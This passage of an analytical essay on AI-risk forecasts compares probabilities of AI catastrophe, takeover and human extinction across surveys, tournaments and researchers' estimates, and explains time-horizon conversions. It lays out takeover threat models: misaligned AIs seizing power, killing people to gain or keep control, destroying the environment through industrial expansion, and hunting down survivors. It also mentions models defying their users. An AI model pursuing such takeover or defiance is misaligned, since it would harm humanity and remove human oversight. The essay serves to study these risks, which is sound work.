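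When no scenario is specified, the experts' median probability for 2050 falls from 62% to 2% as the death threshold rises from 50 people to a tenth of humanity. A journalist could accurately report either figure as the chance experts give to an AI disaster by mid-century.

Even the institute has compared forecasts of different events. It contrasted the experts' 0.3% and 2% with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it described as Amodei's estimate, although his own statement mentioned neither extinction nor a date. If he did mean extinction, his estimate is more than twelve times the experts' 2% for a far less deadly catastrophe by 2050. The figures may hardly conflict if he meant something milder.

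### From catastrophe to extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran from June to October 2022, asked the same people about catastrophe and extinction. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in various global risks, but only about 30 of the specialists were AI experts. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, and the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted other experts' and superforecasters' answers and scored well if they came close.

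The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar published the median forecasts for AI:

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Any extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe, because the population would have to shrink by an average of 60% every five years to fall from eight billion to 5,000 in the 78 years after the tournament. Subtracting the experts' 3% chance of extinction from their 12% chance of catastrophe therefore leaves 9 percentage points for disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity but leave at least 5,000 survivors. On their figures, a catastrophe by 2100 has a 25% chance (3 ÷ 12) of ending in extinction. For superforecasters,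 the corresponding results are 1.75 percentage points (2.13 − 0.38) and about 18% (0.38 ÷ 2.13). These results come from group medians, so they are only a rough guide to what a typical participant believed.

For 2030, the same division gives about 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Perhaps forecasters expected early AI systems to be capable of killing very large numbers of people but not everyone. The two groups also disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. For 2050, the experts' estimate for catastrophe was about 7 times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction was about 37 times as high.

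Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes three ways an outcome could fall between the thresholds. Humans might fight a war against AI and win. An AI without aims of its own might cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping terrorists build a biological weapon, but be unable to cause extinction. Or AI might defeat humanity and let the survivors live. Only the last would be an AI takeover.

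Some teams in the tournament doubted that AI would cause human extinction because millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that AI systems might use up resources that people need, or make the planet uninhabitable by cooling it, which would threaten people in remote places too.

The choice of threshold can change which danger looks worse. Superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 a 4% chance, nearly twice the figure for AI. But they put the chance of extinction at 0.074% from nuclear weapons and 0.38% from AI, about five times as high. As Astral Codex Ten points out, people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could hunt them down.

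Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower probabilities, especially for extinction. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave catastrophe by 2100 a median of 1.82%, close to the 2.13% for all superforecasters. Their median for extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the wider group's. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. They may know each other's opinions without knowing more about the next century.

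Assuming that powerful AI arrives changed the estimates about as much as the choice of threshold did. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. The median among the AI experts who replied rose from 2% to 6%.

The XPT's figures are now mainly of historical interest, because it took place before the release of ChatGPT and its two groups failed to converge, but they are still useful for comparison with LEAP's. The XPT's AI experts gave catastrophe by 2050 a 5% chance in 2022, while LEAP's experts gave it 2% in 2026, after four years of very fast progress. The drop may reflect differences between the panels rather than less worry among experts. About 42% of the XPT's experts, across all fields, had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of its superforecasters,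 and worry about AI is common in that movement.

Forecasters were already using several death tolls in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran a survey in Oxford. The institute and Hadshar list two of its results, a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 and a 5% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. Taken literally, these figures imply that a superintelligence that killed a billion people would be certain to kill everyone else. More likely, rounding hid a small difference, since someone who thought 5.4% and 4.6% would probably write 5% for both. Even so, the results differ greatly from those of the XPT, whose experts expected three out of four catastrophes to leave survivors.

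### A million deaths, or $100 billion

In 2024 Samotsvety's forecasters estimated the chance that various dangers would directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. For AI, the six individual answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and the group's published figure was 10%. The ordinary mean of the six is about 17% and the median is 13%. Samotsvety used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low answers more influence than an ordinary mean does.

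One of the forecasters explained where a high estimate came from. This person gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. If it arrived, the chance of a million deaths from AI was 70%, and if it didn't, 20%. The overall probability was

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40.

The calculation counts wars fought with AI as deaths due to AI. In another comment in the same survey, a respondent doubted whether such wars should count, so some of the fortyfold difference between the lowest and highest answers may come from respondents reading the question differently.

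A Delphi study produced much higher figures over a shorter period. In this kind of study, participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took additional precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 21.0% for cyberattacks and weapons. Even with "pragmatic" precautions, every risk stayed above 5%.

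LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.3% chance, about one-seventieth of the Delphi study's highest figure. The two studies use the word "catastrophe" very differently. MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the Delphi study's severity scale, lists ten kinds of harm with five levels each. Any of these would reach the top level, "catastrophic":

- more than a million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity
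- the collapse of infrastructure across a continent or the world
- property damage or financial loss of $100 billion or more
- environmental devastation across a continent, or global ecological collapse
- the breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide
- systemic oppression on a global scale, or the complete abolition of rights
- global democratic collapse, or authoritarian lock-in
- a total surveillance state, or a global loss of privacy

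If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts rated it by the most severe one. A disaster with no deaths could therefore be rated as catastrophic as one that killed ten million people.

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others. It was originally $10 billion, but the researchers raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage every year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that people reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, or about $105 billion over five years at that rate. Much of this crime may have had nothing to do with AI. But LEAP's median expert expected the annual figure to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly, so an expert in the Delphi study could easily have been thinking of expensive fraud.

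Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold of one million deaths was lower than the XPT's, which was about 800 million. They also doubt that the ten kinds of harm are equally severe, since authoritarian lock-in might be closer to more than 100 million deaths than to one million. They add that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

The threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reports medians. The Delphi experts were not trained forecasters, and they rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered on each. Specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. Nobody can say how much each difference contributes without the same people's answers on both thresholds.

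The study included no question about the chance of at least one catastrophe. Adding up the 24 probabilities would not give that chance, because the categories overlap and one disaster could make others more likely. If an AI with dangerous capabilities helped someone make a biological weapon, the event would fit both of the highest-rated categories.

### Slow disasters and shared causes

A definition of catastrophe based on deaths needs a time limit, and a short limit excludes slow disasters. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably no event in recorded history would meet the XPT's definition. The Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over several decades. If a disaster killed 20% evenly over twenty years, about 5% would die in each five-year period, which is too few to meet the definition.

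The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could fall outside the definition in the same way. AI-run businesses might slowly price people out of food and land, with deaths rising over a century. Deaths in each five-year period could stay below the threshold until very late, even if the process had become irreversible long before. Samotsvety's one-year limit is stricter and would exclude an AI-related disaster that killed 900,000 people a year for a decade, or nine million in total.

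A longer period would include more of these disasters, but it would also make their victims harder to distinguish from people who would have died anyway. Around 60 million people die each year in ordinary times, or between 3% and 4% of the world's population over five years.

Even in a fast disaster, people may disagree about whether AI was the cause. Samotsvety lets one event count under several headings, so an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count as an AI disaster, a biological attack and a world war. Because the headings can overlap, their probabilities can't be added together. One forecaster thought it might be hard to classify a takeover by misaligned AI, perhaps because it could look like a war.

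LEAP shows how much the answer depends on this judgement. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of an AI-related one. The institute also calculated the AI-related share of each expert's total, and the median share was 67%, compared with about 30% under slow progress. Experts with a high share argued that AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Those with a low share thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right. Two experts could therefore expect the same pandemic and disagree only about whether to call it AI-related.

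A reader made a similar objection to the Delphi study in a comment on Peter Slattery's summary, *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). The reader wondered how much the probabilities would change if the questions covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If they barely changed, AI might not have increased the danger at all, but might have become associated with every risk because people now use it for almost everything.

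Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by estimating deaths from any cause, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress. A judge would then only have to count deaths, and the difference between the two estimates would indicate how much danger a forecaster thinks faster AI adds. The comparison is imperfect because a world with rapid AI progress might differ in other ways, such as more tension between the great powers. The estimates would also reflect any lives that AI saves, for example by helping to stop a pandemic, which a question about deaths caused by AI leaves out.

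### Loss of control without deaths

A severity threshold based on deaths, however low, excludes an AI takeover in which nobody dies. Someone who gives a bloodless takeover a 30% chance and an AI catastrophe a 1% chance would answer 1% to LEAP's question. So would someone who gives a catastrophe the same chance but expects humans to stay in charge. Lowering the threshold from a tenth of humanity to 50 people would not help tell them apart.

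The Delphi study's scale includes some political outcomes, such as authoritarian lock-in, but combines them with deaths and financial losses in a single probability. LEAP's Wave 9 had a separate question about politics. It used the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters can therefore ask checkable questions about some outcomes that involve no deaths. But the index measures how countries are governed, and a country could keep its elections and courts while AI systems made every important decision.

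## How often an AI takeover would mean human extinction

Someone who thinks an AI takeover is 30% likely might put extinction at 29% or at 1%, depending on what they expect AI systems to do with people once they hold power. A conditional probability links the two figures:

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover).

People who treat takeover and extinction as one outcome are in effect setting the chance that a takeover causes extinction to 100%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who predicts extinction has to make a separate case for it, explaining why nobody could stop the disaster, survive it or preserve a few people through it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND scientist similarly argued that killing every human would be harder than science fiction suggests.

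### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, on average, and would have about a 25% chance of causing literal human extinction. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

Greenblatt counts an event as a takeover if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, but not if they acquire it through deals with people and largely honour those deals. Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years, unless people knowingly choose to die out. "Death" here also includes rewiring someone's brain without their consent so that they become a different person, and uploading someone (copying their mind into a computer) if they would object even after thinking it over.

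A takeover could kill people in three ways. AIs might kill to gain power or to keep it, and failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Once in power, AIs might expand industry so fast that they boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials. They might also actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition.

Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AIs gave no weight to human survival. But moving people into shelters would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AIs would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive to spare people might be enough.

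Such a motive could come from training, which might leave the AIs caring slightly about people. It could also come from trade, if aliens the AIs later met were willing to give them something in return for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt includes "acausal" trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same.

He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. An AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that any of them that stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or an AI might never get around to it, as human organisations often neglect their most trivial priorities. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is then

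0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

which Greenblatt rounds to 70%. He raises it a little because the AIs might care much more than this, or might not want rapid expansion at all. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
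| AIs that want people dead or transformed | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | Not given; 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or to about 22% if the causes are independent, and Greenblatt rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share killed is

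0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%.

On these numbers, even a takeover with survivors kills an average of 2.8 billion of today's eight billion people.

Greenblatt later became slightly more pessimistic. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised his estimate of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If the 25% also refers to expansion alone, and his estimates for the other causes are unchanged, the overall chance of extinction rises to about 32%.

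Several readers thought Greenblatt had underestimated how many people would be killed during a takeover. He had relied partly on the history of coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. The readers replied that coup leaders need people to rule and foreign countries to trade with, while AIs with enough robots would need neither and would be safer without intelligent opponents. Greenblatt answered that AIs could build up power gradually, that mass killing early on would risk a stronger human response, and that by the end it would hardly improve their chances. His answer works best for AIs that are able to wait. He accepts that weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise.

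### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think an AI takeover would so rarely leave survivors that the distinction between takeover and extinction hardly matters. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They expect a superintelligence to use up the Earth for resources in pursuit of some other goal. They give no percentage, and they say the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty.

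Yudkowsky accepts that sparing people would take few resources, but doesn't think this gives an AI any reason to do it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, it would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks. Greenblatt agrees that an AI wouldn't spare people merely because doing so would take few resources, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it would have a motive to.

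Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a slight concern for people would help. They argue that only an AI that cared about people in exactly the right way would let them flourish. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they imagine an AI with millions of preferences, including one for free people getting what they want. Its other preferences would probably distort that one. The AI might edit people to make them more to its liking, much as people might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. It might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

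Many of these futures contain living people, so they are stronger evidence that survivors would have bad lives than that everyone would die. Greenblatt's definition of death makes this distinction less sharp, since it includes some kinds of forced editing. In a reply to him, Soares stressed their agreement that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humans in something like a zoo. Soares considered the survival scenarios too exotic to need a caveat when warning people about the basic danger.

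One reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't imply spending a little on it. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that slightly preferred to keep the Earth might likewise choose an extra galaxy every time. Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however much that share could buy. People often have motives like this, and few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain another galaxy. He thinks ordinary commercial training could plausibly give AIs similar motives, but he doesn't consider this guaranteed.

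Another reader accepted the structure of the argument but couldn't give more than 10–15% to the AIs caring even a little. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% gives

0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12,

so the chance that industrial expansion kills most people rises from about 30%, before his small adjustments, to 88%. This one input can therefore account for most of the distance between Greenblatt and people who expect near-certain extinction. The reader's reason was that making an AI care about people in the right way would require alignment to go very well, and then it probably wouldn't take over in the first place. A takeover would itself be evidence that the AI didn't care. That seems a good reason to go below whatever figure one would give for AIs in general, but it doesn't show how far below.

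Before Greenblatt's essay, a commenter on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* had already disputed that a takeover would almost certainly involve billions of deaths. The commenter gave that outcome "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" and complained that the post didn't explain why the chance should be even as high as 50%.

### Levin's two peaks

If an AI takeover would kill 50% of people on average, that could mean that half of humanity is sure to die, or that there is a 50% chance everyone dies and a 50% chance nobody does. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects something much closer to the second and argues that Greenblatt gives too much weight to takeovers that kill billions and leave billions alive.

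Levin doubts that people would let an AI's industry destroy their environment. If the oceans were about to boil, people would fight desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest lived on, the AI would have to care enough about people to choose a less deadly route to power, but not enough to avoid the collateral damage.

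He also argues that societies limit their losses until their defences fail, and then lose a great deal at once. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it is defeated. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Finally, he questions whether a rogue AI would calmly weigh the downsides of sparing people, since today's models often seem irrational or self-consciously malicious when they defy their users.

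The airliner comparison is weak because passengers go through the same crash, while eight billion people live in very different places. The Black Death killed a large share of humanity but left most people alive. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, since an AI, unlike a plague, could hunt down survivors who threatened it.

Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. He gives 8% to a death toll between 1% and 99% of humanity, and 63% to one below 1%. If AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die on average. He doesn't show how he gets from the first three numbers to the last, but they fit if every takeover kills more than 1% of humanity and the middle group of cases averages 50%:

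(0.29 × 100% + 0.08 × 50%) ÷ 0.37 ≈ 89%.

On this reading, the 63% contains no takeovers. If 10 of those 63 percentage points were instead takeovers in which almost nobody died, the average would drop to about 70% (0.33 ÷ 0.47). Levin and Greenblatt may therefore disagree partly about how often a takeover would kill almost nobody, or even about whether to call such an event a takeover. Levin's figures also don't give a separate chance of extinction, because he puts the zoo in the same category. Greenblatt would count people in the zoo as survivors.

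### Historical comparisons

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so all these estimates depend on reasoning about how AIs would behave. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to find a starting point in history instead, using reference classes, which are groups of past events similar enough to suggest a rough probability. The classes included the arrival of unusually intelligent species, known extinction threats such as asteroids, earlier inventions, defective products, and the power of governments and companies.

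Depending on how the classes were combined, the estimated probability of extinction from superhuman AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages of about 0.03% to 4%. The estimated share of humanity's present resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. Freitas-Groff was surprised that the share of resources was so much higher than the probability of extinction. Humans' effect on other species shows the same pattern. Humans use about half of the world's land, but one projection is that about 16% of mammal species will go extinct within a century.

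Freitas-Groff describes the work as a "rough, non-academic exercise", and small choices change the results greatly. About half of large-animal species died out soon after humans arrived, so one could take 50% as the chance that a newly intelligent species wipes out another. But the other great apes are intelligent too and have caused no known extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divides the figure by eight, the number of great ape species, and gets about 6%. Dividing by the 450 primate species instead gives 0.1%. Freitas-Groff gets another set of figures by fitting curves to the deaths caused by AI so far, but none of the curves passed a test of fit.

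Dividing the 4% for extinction by the 16% for control gives 25%, which matches Greenblatt's estimate by coincidence. Pairing the lowest average for extinction with the highest for control gives about 0.1%. More importantly, the control figure is an expected share of resources, based partly on how much work machines could automate, and AI could do that work under human direction. Freitas-Groff notes that "takeover" in this sense might even increase humanity's potential. The comparison supports the modest claim that a newcomer can gain a great deal of power without wiping out those already there.

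It also suggests that speed matters. Humans appear to have wiped out 62–80% of large-animal species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Eurasia and Africa. If AI resembles humans in this respect, a sudden takeover would be more likely to end in extinction than a gradual one.

### Three answers from one view

Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris wrote in 2026 that he put AI takeover within the next ten years at about 35%, and that he mostly agreed with Greenblatt about what would follow. Using Greenblatt's original figures, his view gives three different answers:

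| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an AI takeover within ten years? | Stated directly | 35% |
| What share of humanity would such a takeover kill, on average? | 0.35 × 0.50 | about 17% |
| How likely is such a takeover to end in extinction? | 0.35 × 0.25 | about 9% |

Shlegeris could truthfully give any of these as his p(doom). The second averages over futures in which nobody, some people or everyone dies in a takeover, so it isn't the probability of a particular disaster. If everyone faces the same danger, it is also the chance that any one person alive today will die this way. Someone who gave takeover the same probability as Shlegeris but thought it would end in extinction 95% of the time would put extinction at about 33%, almost four times his figure.

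The answers also cover different periods. The 35% is for a takeover by about 2036, but Greenblatt allows another 300 years for extinction to follow, so the last human could die as late as the 2330s. The 9% therefore covers a much longer period than Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which is for extinction within ten years. Greenblatt gives no period for the 50% of people killed, but presumably means the first few decades after a takeover, because nearly everyone now alive would die of other causes within 300 years anyway.

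How much the period matters depends on when the deaths would come. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) represents the danger after a takeover as a hazard m(t), the rate at which humanity risks extinction at time t. The probability that humanity survives until time t is then

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

If the hazard were constant, a 25% chance of extinction over 300 years would mean about 0.1% a year, and about 1% in the first ten years after a takeover. Multiplying that 1% by Shlegeris's 35% gives about 0.3%. With no time limit, the same hazard would eventually make extinction certain.

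Greenblatt expects most of the danger to come early, from the struggle for power and the industrial expansion that follows, so a constant hazard doesn't fit his account. Shlegeris seems to expect early deaths too, since he called takeover the main reason he expects massive loss of life in the next decade. His probability of extinction by 2036 is therefore probably well above 0.3%, but it must be below 9% if a takeover late in the decade could take several years to kill everyone.

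## Time horizons: risk by a date, per decade and after powerful AI arrives

Estimates of AI risk use four kinds of time window:

- By a date. LEAP's experts forecast catastrophe by 2050, for example. This window gets shorter every year.
- Within so many years. Hubinger gave more than 10% for the next ten years. Anyone who repeats such an estimate a year later has moved the deadline back by a year.
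- Within so many years of powerful AI, meaning AI able to do nearly all human work. In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans die within ten years of such AI at 20%. The ten years start when it arrives, which may never happen.
- Ever. Fridman's 10% apparently has no deadline.

### Converting a cumulative probability into a rate

To compare different windows, one needs a rate h(t): the chance per unit of time that the disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The survival formula used earlier for the years after a takeover applies to any such rate, and the cumulative probability of disaster is one minus its result:

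F(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

If the rate never changes, this simplifies to

F(t) = 1 − exp(−ht).

In a February 2026 survey of people who lead work on existential risk, the median answer for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Counting 74 years from 2026, a constant rate has to satisfy 1 − exp(−74h) = 0.25, so h is about 0.0039, or 0.39% a year. The risk per decade is then

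1 − exp(−10 × 0.0039) ≈ 3.8%.

Now take someone who expects a 10% risk in every decade. There are 7.4 decades until 2100, so this person's cumulative risk is

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 54%.

At constant rates, the 10% estimate implies more than twice the survey respondents' risk by 2100, even though the person who gave it would look less worried than they do on a list of p(doom) figures.

Multiplying 10% by 7.4 gives 74%, which is too high because it ignores the chance that the disaster has already happened. Multiplication works well only for small risks. At 1% per decade, it gives 7.4% by 2100, compared with 7.2% from the formula.

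The table converts some familiar estimates in the same way, with a mild and an alarming reading of Musk's answer.

| Estimate | Per decade | By 2100, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 survey: 25% before 2100 | 3.8% | 25% |
| Hinton: 10–20% within three decades | 3.5–7.2% | 23–42% |
| Hubinger: more than 10% within ten years | More than 10% | More than 54% |
| Musk, mild reading: 10% within ten years | 10% | 54% |
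| Musk, alarming reading: 20% within five years | 36% | 96% |

These estimates also cover different outcomes. The last column shows what each figure would imply if the risk were constant over time. None of the speakers claimed that it was, and their views may be very different.

### Why a constant rate misleads

Asteroid impacts are about as likely in one decade as in another, so a constant rate suits them. The risk from AI probably changes much more over time. If only powerful AI could cause extinction, the risk would be zero until it arrived. The risk might then be high for a few years, until people had either lost control of it or found a reliable way to keep control.

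Suppose three people all give a 25% risk by 2100 but expect it at different times:

| When the danger comes | By 2036 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same rate every year | 3.8% | 8.9% | 25% |
| Only from 2030 to 2040 | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| Only from 2060 to 2070 | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Hubinger could agree with the survey's median despite the large gap between them in the previous table. If the risk is 10% by 2036 and 25% by 2100, the chance of escaping falls from 90% to 75% over those 64 years, which requires a risk of only about 2.8% per decade. Someone could instead give 10% by 2036 and 12% by 2100 because they expect humanity to be fairly safe once it has survived the arrival of powerful AI.

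Most people don't know when powerful AI will arrive, so their estimates average over many possible dates. Someone who thinks the last two patterns in the table are equally likely would put the risk at about 8% by 2036, 12.5% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. The average rises fairly steadily, even though the danger lasts only ten years in each pattern.

How much a safe period should lower an estimate also depends on the pattern. If nothing has gone wrong by 2050, someone who believes in the constant rate should lower their estimate for 2100 from 25% to about 18%, since a third of the time has passed, while someone who expected all the danger in the 2060s should keep theirs at 25%.

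### Ord and Thorstad on temporary high risk

Estimates with no deadline depend on whether the danger ever ends. Ord believes humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period, which he calls the Precipice. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said it is easy to show that the risk of extinction used to be below about 1 in 1,000 per century. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and at that level of risk it would have had only a 14% chance of lasting this long. Ord thinks the risk rose sharply with nuclear weapons and has kept rising. He puts existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6 from all causes and 1 in 10 from AI alone.

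Ord calls this situation "unsustainable" and expects it to be resolved within the next few centuries. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries and a 0.4% chance of surviving thirty. The high risk must therefore end fairly soon, either because humanity becomes safe or because humanity is gone. Ord hopes for safety because he thinks people cause the greatest risks and can therefore reduce them.

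In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the hypothesis that risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false, and *High risk, low reward*, the published version of the paper, calls it a "questionable empirical assumption".

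Thorstad starts with a simple model in which every century is worth v and humanity faces the same extinction risk r in each. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four times v, the value of one century. At 0.1%, it is nearly a thousand times v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv at any level of risk. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2% risk, because when the risk is higher there is more of it to remove but a shorter expected future to protect.

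Reducing risk is much more valuable if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. In Thorstad's calculations, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 160 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same reduction is worth only three centuries. The view that the risk is high and that reducing it matters enormously therefore depends on the danger being brief and the safety afterwards being nearly complete.

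Thorstad finds three reasons for expecting the risk to fall from 20% to 0.01% too weak. The first is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes that civilisation as a whole will grow more patient, prudent and united, but Thorstad says Ord gives few details of how this would happen or how much it would help. If a country with 5% of the world's population began to act for everyone, it would be considering twenty times as many people, which might make reducing the risk twenty times as important to it, but the risk would have to fall by a factor of 2,000.

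Economic growth might also make people safer. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, people gain less from extra consumption as they get richer and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument that the risk is temporary. But in the model, the danger comes from consumption, while the people most worried about extinction usually blame technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids from Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also describes what would happen if societies spent their money optimally, but in practice each country has a reason to leave the cost of protecting the world to others.

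The third reason is settling other planets. It would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at 1 in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over the Earth would fail against a few colonists on Mars. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, but they are probably thousands of years away.

Readers disputed the argument in the comments on a forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. One thought it absurd that even a 0.01% risk per century, if it never fell, would leave humanity almost no chance of lasting ten billion years. Thorstad answered that in most models humanity can survive indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling fast enough. Under the survival formula, if the rate starts at 0.2 per century and halves every century, the future rates add up to 0.4, and humanity has a chance of exp(−0.4),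 or 67%, of never going extinct. If the rate instead falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its starting level in successive centuries, the total grows without limit and extinction is certain in the long run.

Another reader argued that high risk followed by low risk is a common pattern. A person's chance of dying rises during an infection and falls on recovery, and hardly anyone faces a one-in-four chance of death year after year. Others replied that risk could rise and fall repeatedly, or jump whenever someone invents a dangerous technology. The reader admitted overlooking repeated rises, but still thought that general considerations alone couldn't show a short dangerous period to be extremely unlikely.

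A forecaster's per-decade risk estimates can fall over time even if they believe the danger never changes, because each decade without a disaster is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is fixed at either 10% or 0.1% per decade, with equal probability. Their average estimate for the first decade is about 5%. After five decades without a disaster, they should give the higher level only a 37% chance, and their average estimate for the next decade falls to 3.8%.

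In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. For AI, this is the biggest gap in his case. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect it either to destroy humanity soon after it arrives or to leave humanity much safer, and his objections to the arguments from wisdom, growth and space settlement don't address that view. The view still needs a defence, though, because each new generation of AI could bring a new chance of losing control. Christiano gave 15% to a takeover by AIs that humans build and another 7% to a later takeover by smarter AIs that those AIs build, but he still thought that nearly all the takeover risk would fall within ten years of powerful AI.

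### The per-decade risk implied by LEAP's forecasts

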